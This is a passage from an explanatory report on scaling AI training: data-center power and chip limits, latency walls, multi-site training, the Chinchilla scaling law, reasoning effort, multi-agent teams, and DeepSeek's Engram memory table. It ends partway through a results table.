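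However, the trend can't continue for long. Five more years of doubling every ten months would produce a single site of about 80 gigawatts, which would cost about $3.5 trillion at today's price per gigawatt.

Chips are also scarce at this scale. By late 2025 manufacturers had delivered roughly 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide, and Colossus 2 now has a tenth as much. The capacity of the largest data center can keep doubling every seven months only if world chip production grows about as fast or one owner takes an ever larger share. Access to chips varies by country. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

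Epoch's forecasts suggest some slowing. In June 2026 it forecast a record of 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, compared with about 5 million if the seven-month trend continued. Epoch includes a planned site only once construction has started, so its forecast may leave out projects that companies can still finish by then.

### What Amdahl's law implies for a million chips

By Amdahl's law, a program that is 99% parallel would run about 91 times faster on 1,000 processors than on one, and just under 100 times faster on a million. The extra 999,000 processors would make it only about 10% faster. A million processors could work at half their full efficiency only if at most about one millionth of the job had to run on a single processor.

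Training a neural network comes close to this. Nearly all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and chips can work on different parts of a table at once. But some steps have to happen in order. Developers feed in the training text in batches, often of several million tokens, and have to update the model's weights after each batch before starting the next. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it.

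Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out how large a training run could become under these constraints. Testing this directly would take millions of chips, so they built a mathematical model and a simulator based on measurements of Nvidia hardware. They found that chips become markedly less efficient in training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run above about 10³¹ FLOP can't finish in three months however many chips it uses.

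### Why moving data makes large training runs less efficient

A developer can divide the work of training among chips in four ways. Different chips can process different parts of the batch, different layers, different slices of a layer's weights or, in a mixture-of-experts model, different experts. Large runs combine several of these methods. Falcon-180B's developers, for example, divided the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the weights within each layer 8 ways, so they used 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

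Each division requires chips to exchange results, and each chip must also fetch numbers from its own memory. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Fetching causes little delay when the tables are large, because multiplying two square tables with *d* rows takes *d*³ multiplications but moves only about 3*d*² numbers. When *d* is below about 900, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

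Larger training runs divide the work into smaller pieces. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as many chips to do 100 times as much training in the same three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla scaling law. By that rule, the developer would train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If the batches stay the same size, each one takes ten times as much arithmetic, but 100 times as many chips share it. Each chip therefore does a tenth as much work per batch, but the chips still have to exchange results.

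In the simulations, H100s fell below 80% of the efficiency that a single chip can sustain once a run passed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. The older A100 did slightly better than the H100 on ordinary models because Nvidia had sped up the H100's arithmetic more than its connections.

This first limit raises the cost of each unit of work. Adding chips still increases the total work done, but each chip contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that efficiency would typically fall with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would do only four to five times as much work.

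New Carlisle is below this limit. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch assumes that a large training run achieves 30% of that. At 30%, the whole site would complete about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months of training one model, and Colossus 2 would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁷. If capacity doubles every seven months, a single site could reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about a year and a half.

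### The latency wall

The second limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before a chip can finish a small operation and pass on the result. Adding chips doesn't shorten this delay. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculates the limit from only a few quantities.

A model with *N* parameters trains on 20*N* tokens. With *B* tokens in a batch, that makes 20*N*/*B* batches, one after another. Each batch passes forwards and backwards through *L* blocks of layers, with two multiplications per block in each direction, which makes 4*L* multiplications in a row. If each takes at least *t* seconds and the whole run may last *T* seconds, then

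*N* ≤ *T* × *B* / (80 × *L* × *t*)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take *t* to be 9 microseconds (millionths of a second), about half for the multiplication and half for the network. Epoch combines this with three months of training, 120 blocks and batches of 4 million tokens. The largest possible model would then have about 400 trillion parameters and take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Each batch takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, and the run consists of nearly two billion batches. Amdahl's law applies again here, because the steps that must happen in order fill the whole three months.

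Where this "latency wall" falls depends heavily on the assumptions. Training compute rises with the square of *N*, so doubling the length of the run or the size of the batches, or halving the number of blocks or the latency, raises the limit fourfold. The point at which efficiency declines shifts similarly.

Developers have little reason to extend training runs. According to Epoch, runs rarely last longer than six months because the hardware and methods may be out of date by the end. Training for six months instead of three would raise the wall to about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP.

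Batch size offers more room to scale, but it is also the main uncertainty in the analysis. After each batch, the training algorithm estimates how to change the weights. More text in a batch makes the estimate more precise, but beyond a "critical batch size" the extra precision hardly helps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. When they used a faster growth rate that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported, the point where efficiency declines rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They considered this rather optimistic. A growth rate from another study would put that point at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

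DeepSeek has already gone beyond 4 million tokens, training its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million. If the largest models could use batches of that size without loss, the formula would put the wall about 250 times higher. The figure of 10³¹ FLOP is therefore a weak basis for a forecast, although the reasoning behind it is sound.

The model's shape also matters, because a model with fewer, wider layers has fewer steps that must run one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance a model would lose with this shape. They inferred the usual relation between size and depth from models in an earlier study, but the designers of those models had not tested whether that relation was the best one.

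Training on more tokens per parameter lowers the limit. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens, over 100 for each of the 288 billion parameters it uses at a time. Using five times as many tokens per parameter means more batches for a model of a given size, which cuts the limit to about a fifth. The simulations also assume that chips never fail.

Better hardware could help, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology can cut latency more than tenfold. In their simulations, a tenfold cut alone extended efficient training only to 10²⁹ FLOP. Linking all the chips with the fast connections that then joined only eight at a time extended it to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and making both changes extended it to 5 × 10³¹. Nvidia now sells racks that link 72 chips with such connections.

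A developer would probably run out of money before reaching the wall. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### Training one model at several sites

A developer who can't get enough power in one place can spread the training across several sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a single developer using many sites. In May 2025 Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

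Epoch's report on decentralized training describes a much larger hypothetical run. It would use a total of 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and connect them with 4,800 km of optical fibre. In about 100 days, it would complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and train a model with 72 trillion parameters, using 4 trillion of them for each token.

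Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its own share of every batch. The sites would then combine their results before changing the weights. With 1.1 billion tokens in a batch, the run would need about 1.8 million batches, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre, but sending the results for so many parameters takes about 220 milliseconds in total, even over links that carry 6 million gigabits a second. These links would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. In the worst case, communication would add five days to the run.

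Distance is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems if the sites need to communicate only once every few seconds. That interval depends on using batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size that Epoch extrapolated from published experiments and 17 times DeepSeek's maximum. With batches of 63 million tokens, the sites would need to exchange results about every 0.3 seconds, and communication would take up most of that time.

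Breakdowns also become a problem as the number of chips grows. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. In conventional training, all the chips work in step, so when one fails, the rest have to wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a way to avoid this. The method builds on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which groups of chips train separate copies of a model and combine them only occasionally.

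In the new version, each group trains its copy on its own share of the text without waiting for the others. The team divides the weights into 24 pieces, and a central program collects each piece once every 24 steps, merges the versions from whichever groups are ready, and sends back the result. A group that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later. In Simon's terms, the chips form a nearly decomposable system, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The trained model is no more modular than before, since every group holds a copy of the whole.

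The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year. A conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue with the rest did useful work with 58% of its capacity, compared with 88% for eight independent groups. With 2.4 million chips, the figures were 40% and 80%. The team also trained a model with 5 billion parameters under the simulated failures. It averaged 69.8 on language tests, against 69.7 for a conventionally trained model.

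Another experiment comes close to a direct test of scalability. The team trained a model with 2 billion parameters and simulated extra computing that became available for part of the run. With 25% extra computing, conventional training took 7% longer than with none, because adding the new chips took more time than they saved. Training with independent groups took 10% less time. Quadrupling the computing for part of the run saved 20% of the time with conventional training and 38% with independent groups. The maximum possible saving was 50%.

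This evidence is limited in scale. The team used thousands of real chips and simulated the rest, and the largest model in its main comparisons had 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works as well on models a hundred times larger, although the Google team found that it compares better with conventional training as models grow. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that DiLoCo reduces communication but combines the copies less well as a result. The method also doesn't remove the latency wall, because each group still has to take its own steps in order.

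Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, but to spread a training run over distant sites when they can't find enough power in one place. Training on volunteers' computers connected over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch considers it unlikely to match the leading companies' computing power this decade (*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*).

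### Bostrom's planet-sized computer

Bostrom estimated how large a system could be and still work as one. He required that a signal be able to make a round trip between any two parts within 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so the two most distant parts could be 0.6 metres apart. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of 0.11 m³, about 80 times that of a human brain. Hofman's wiring limit is much lower, at 3,500 cm³.

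For optical signals, Bostrom gives a volume of about 6 × 10¹⁷ m³, the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume is about 1,050 km across, which corresponds to a signal speed of about 70% of the speed of light in a vacuum, close to the speed in optical fibre. At the full speed of light, the volume would be about three times as large.

The arithmetic is right, but 10 milliseconds is far too slow for the most closely connected parts of a training run. The latency wall is based on an assumed 9 microseconds per multiplication, including communication. In that time, a signal could travel through at most about 0.9 km of fibre and back, roughly the distance across a large campus. If every multiplication had to wait 10 milliseconds for a signal to cross Bostrom's computer, then by the same formula a three-month run could train a model with at most about 330 billion parameters, using 1.3 × 10²⁵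 FLOP. That is about a fortieth of the compute xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025, by Epoch's estimate.

A larger machine can do better if its designers keep the chips that communicate most often close together. Epoch's 23-site plan does this by keeping the exchanges between layers inside each data center and sending only the combined results over long distances. Bostrom's calculation also includes only the signal's travel time, not the amount of data to be sent. In Epoch's plan, travel time accounts for 24 of the 220 milliseconds, and sending the data takes nearly all the rest.

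## From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5: what extra computing power buys

A bigger data center is an advantage only if the models trained there are more capable. For years, OpenAI trained each numbered generation of GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, with about 100 times as much compute as the last, and each was clearly better. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, and still beat it on many useful tasks such as coding and search.

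That judgement comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which gives no totals and calls the exact numbers uncertain, but considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more training compute. Outside estimates for the two models are rough. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5's at about 2 × 10²⁶. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 that continued the old trend would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone.

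Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. Most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Even the final run's compute can be hard to define. If a large model generates training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

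### Where OpenAI put the compute instead

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stages that shape a model for use. Around September 2024, they found they could get more from post-training by giving the model problems, letting it write out long chains of reasoning, and adjusting its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch estimates that tripling the compute for this training improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

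In Epoch's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost only $4 million. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance, so a total of $22 million would achieve the same performance as $202 million. It calls the tenfold figure rough because the data were limited and the saving varied between tests.

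OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but each practice attempt costs more with a larger model, and the method needs many experiments and good problems, which take time to design. Epoch thinks competition left OpenAI too little time. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This account of OpenAI's motives is an outsider's inference, but it fits the prices. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of the earlier GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, 10 times GPT-4o's price.

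Developers could not keep scaling up post-training for long without greatly increasing total compute. By one estimate that Epoch cites, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, and tripling it after that would double the total for the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

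The prediction was probably right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the model in September 2026, it described the training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to discuss the model's size or design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute, and no independent estimate seems to be public. If 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran for three months at 30% of their peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, they would complete about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three times the figure above for GPT-4.5. The real run may have been much shorter or longer.

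Public estimates for other models from 2026 are scarce. In September, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this is a guess.

### The formula behind the belief in size

OpenAI's hundredfold steps were a bet that error falls predictably as models grow. The best-known formula for this comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models in 2022. The models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and each learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. No comparable formula exists for brains, because nobody can raise 400 people with brains of chosen sizes. The DeepMind team fitted its results with

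*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and *L* is the average over a large body of text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict every word of a document. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. The constants *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

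The team estimated the best balance between *N* and *D* in three ways. Two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for its own model, Chinchilla, while the third, a fitted formula, gave about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy to an error in how the formula was fitted. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Refitting the formula to these results gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. One of the original team's lead researchers confirmed that the team's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors that it should have added up.

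The table compares the two fits for a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and for one with ten times as many of each. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so the second model needs 100 times as much compute.

| Fit | *E* | *A* | *a* | *B* | *b* | Loss at 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Loss at 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.921 | 1.806 |
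| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.974 | 1.886 |

On the corrected fit, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 4.4%. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. However, most of the loss is *E*, the part that no model can remove. The rest falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

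Both predictions extrapolate beyond the data. The larger model has over 40 times as many parameters as the biggest one in the experiments. The constants are also uncertain, and the standard error on *B* is more than half its value.

Later research has supported the advice about balancing model size and data more than the exact numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the advice held up. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers' choices about training and fitting can change their conclusions, and that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that usually predicts better. For models far outside the fitted range, its error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's in one test, but only slightly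 lower in another.

The Chinchilla formula leaves out the later stages of training, so by 2026 it is mainly useful for explaining why companies built bigger models.

### From lower error to better work

A drop in loss of 0.088 per token has a large effect over a passage, because the probability that a model assigns to the passage is the product of its probabilities for each token. The lower loss makes a typical 100-token passage about 6,400 times as probable (*e* to the power of 8.77).

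The same compounding affects work with many steps, as it did for Simon's watchmaker Tempus. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task about 5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 37% of the time. The example exaggerates the effect for models that detect and correct their mistakes.

But a lower loss doesn't necessarily improve performance on any particular task. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a better guess at a surname in a news report lowers it as much as a better guess at the next line of a proof. A model may already do the task nearly perfectly, or remain so far from doing it that the improvement makes no visible difference. The loss also doesn't measure what a model gains in post-training, such as the habit of checking its work.

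GPT-4.5 seems to have improved about as much as its extra pre-training would predict. tmychow estimated how test scores rise with pre-training compute using eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta had released over eight months. GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 was on that trend or slightly above it. This is only modest evidence, because it relies on one company's models and an outsider's figure for GPT-4.5's compute. If it is right, GPT-4.5 disappointed people mainly because a cheaper method had overtaken it.

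### Letting a model reason for longer

A company can also spend compute each time somebody uses the model, by letting it reason longer before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to work on pre-training and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning models. OpenAI offers five levels of effort, so customers can choose how much reasoning to pay for.

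The model is the same at each of these levels, so comparing them is an unusually clean test of what extra reasoning adds. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 43, 52, 55, 55 and 57, from the lowest effort to the highest, on an index that combines tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Extra reasoning therefore raised the score by 14 points without further training, and nine of those points came from the first step up.

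The highest setting is slow and expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, the average task on the index cost $6.24 and took 19.2 minutes, compared with a median of 12.6 minutes for comparable models. Astra produced fewer tokens over the whole index than the median model (54 million against 73 million), but OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens, five times the median price.

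Having a model reason for ten times as long takes about as much arithmetic as getting the same answer from a model ten times the size. The larger model needs that much arithmetic for every question, in addition to what its training took, while the smaller one can reserve long reasoning for hard questions. But longer reasoning depends on earlier training. A model that never learned a fact can't reliably deduce it, and one with poor post-training may spend the extra tokens repeating the same steps.

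Chips' ability to run AI agents is also improving faster than their raw arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running models also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

### Putting more copies on the job

The third way to use extra compute is to run several copies of a model at once. This works best on short questions with one right answer. If five copies are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller.

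Longer tasks require the copies to cooperate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as a web search, and uses the result to choose the next one. Independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their outputs without checking them. Centralized teams had a coordinator, decentralized teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams did both. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations.

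In the experiment, a single agent had as many reasoning steps in total as a whole team. The experiment therefore tests whether dividing a fixed amount of compute among several agents helps, which is a harder test than giving the team more compute than the single agent.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
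| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but their results depended heavily on the task. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read regulatory news while another searched a company's filings and a third assessed its operations, and a coordinator could then combine their findings. Teams did badly at planning in the game *Minecraft* because each step depended on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job needed doing. Amdahl's law applies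 here again, and the messages between agents add further overhead.

Teams of agents also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though office tasks were an exception. If this pattern holds, better models will gain less from teamwork on today's tasks, but teams may regain their advantage on harder ones.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

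The small differences in the table deserve little weight. The researchers used only 20 tasks each for software bugs and command-line work because testing was so expensive, and a gap of 2% could easily be due to chance. The large effects in finance and planning are more convincing, because the results for all four kinds of team moved in the same direction. The teams had no more than four agents, and the newest models were GPT-5 and others from 2025.

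Larger teams have been less well measured. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination increasingly offset these savings. However, token use does not show whether the extra agents made better software.

### The dispute over diminishing returns

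Critics of scaling can cite GPT-4.5 as evidence, along with the 4.4% drop in loss for a hundred times the compute. They can also point out that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but did not clearly outperform its best rivals on standard tests.

Text may run short as well. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of *C* FLOP needs √(*C*/0.3) tokens, or about 800 trillion for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. After counting images, audio and video, and allowing for poor quality and repeated use, it estimated that developers would by then have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The LessWrong post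 is more pessimistic and expects a 2028 model trained with only 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to need 4.5 times as much data as will be available.

A bigger model can't fully compensate for a shortage of training text. On the corrected fit, a model of unlimited size trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the 1.886 of the model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Developers can have models write more training text, and Epoch thinks this could increase the supply substantially, but calls that view speculative.

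Time is another limit. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that this source of growth may end after 2027.

Supporters of scaling reply that companies have kept finding more compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Its 2024 report found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the most likely obstacle. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2, which could write only rudimentary text, to GPT-4. Supporters can also cite Astra, OpenAI's largest run, which the company says scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics.

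Astra is ambiguous evidence of the effect of extra computing power, because OpenAI changed its methods as well as its scale. High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Better algorithms complicate the argument, because they let a smaller training run match a larger one. Besides the tenfold saving from reasoning techniques, the LessWrong post suggests that mixture-of-experts designs are worth a threefold to sixfold increase in compute, depending on how small a share of the model handles each token. Epoch finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and price competition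 account for part of that fall, so algorithms alone have contributed less.

These savings don't prove critics' claim that ingenuity matters more than size, because a company with a better algorithm can still use it on a larger cluster. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a different method, so comparing them doesn't show how good GPT-5 would have been with more compute. A fair test would hold the method fixed and change only the scale, as the experiments behind the Chinchilla formula did.

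Those experiments do imply diminishing returns. On the corrected fit, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 50 times as much compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that increase takes about two and a half years. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would take more than five and a half years, unless better algorithms made up the difference.

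## Adding memory to a language model: the Engram lookup table

Developers can add memory as well as computing power to an AI system. Forecasters often support this advantage by comparing human working memory with a model's context window, though the two are measured in different units. A person can hold four or five chunks in mind at a time, while some language models accept a million tokens. A chunk is anything a person has learned to treat as a single item, such as a familiar face or a whole proverb, whereas a token may be a fragment of a word. A context window is also more like a page that a reader can look back at than like the few items the reader has in mind.

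Estimates of a person's long-term memory differ by a factor of ten thousand. Bostrom, in the passage that AI Impacts reprints, cites about a billion bits. This agrees with a 1986 calculation by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, based on tests of how quickly people learn and forget new material. Over 70 years of waking life, a billion bits is about two-thirds of a bit per second. Hofman gives 1.25 × 10¹² bytes, which he credits to Christopher Cherniak and to his own earlier work. That is 10¹³ bits, which suggests a count of one bit for each of ten trillion connections between neurons.

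Landauer's method measures how much people can show they have learned, while a count of connections estimates how much the tissue could hold if each connection stored something separate. Neither figure is equivalent to a disk's capacity. A billion bits would store about a minute of phone video, but someone who remembers a film keeps its plot and a few scenes rather than its pixels. The brain also uses its connections to think, so they are not blank storage, and nobody can write a chosen file to them and read it back exactly.

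The weights of an ordinary language model likewise both hold its facts and do its processing. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, described a design called Engram that partly separates the two. The team, from Peking University and DeepSeek, started from the observation that a model can't look up a familiar phrase and has to work it out again every time. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented "Wales" as a country after two layers, as part of a royal title after four, and as Diana herself only after six.

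### How a few tokens become an address

Engram stores rows of numbers in large tables. Training sets these numbers along with the network's other weights, so nobody can read facts directly from the tables.

At each point in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three. At the end of "Princess of Wales", for instance, it takes "of Wales" and the whole phrase. It treats tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple", as the same, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation, then turns each sequence into a row number in the table, so the same words always lead to the same rows.

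The tables are far too small to give every sequence its own row. The version that DeepSeek later released distinguishes about 99,000 tokens, which can form 9.8 billion pairs, but each table has only about 16 million rows, or one for every 600 or so possible pairs. Most pairs never occur in real text, but some unrelated phrases still share a row. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table. Two phrases that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the other seven.

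Engram joins the rows it has retrieved into one long list and calculates a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of this material enters the network:

gate = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *h* is the list of *d* numbers that the network has computed so far for the current token, and *k* is a list of the same length computed from the retrieved rows. Engram rescales both lists to a standard size, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns the result into the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The gate is high if the rows fit the context and close to zero if they don't, perhaps because the phrase has another meaning or shares its row with an unrelated one. Engram also computes a second list from the rows, multiplies it by the gate and adds the result to the network's numbers at that layer.

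The table's position matters because the gate depends on what the network has already computed. The team tried inserting a single table at each layer of a 12-layer model in turn, and the second layer worked best. By then the network had completed one round of attention, the step in which it draws information from earlier tokens, so the gate had some context to use. The table helped less in deeper layers because the network had already done much of the computation that a lookup could save.

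### Why the table can sit in cheaper memory

AI chips have a limited amount of very fast, expensive memory. A mixture-of-experts model normally keeps its experts there, because each layer selects the experts for a token only when the token reaches it. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so a server can calculate them in advance and fetch the rows from its ordinary memory while the chip is still working on the first layer. A larger table doesn't increase the amount of data fetched, since each token still needs the same number of rows.

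Cheng and colleagues tested this by attaching a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion. With the whole table in ordinary memory, the model's output fell 2.8%, from 6,316 to 6,140 tokens per second. A 4-billion-parameter model slowed by 1.9%. Storing the most common phrases on the chip might reduce these losses. However, the team tested only small models with prototype software, and a commercial service also uses the same connections for other work.

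### A comparison with a model of equal size

Bigger models usually perform better, so a fair test of Engram has to compare models of the same size. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active for each token. They trained a second model with the same total and active parameter counts, but replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both models learned from the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. The team also trained a larger model with 55 selectable experts and a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

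| Test | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

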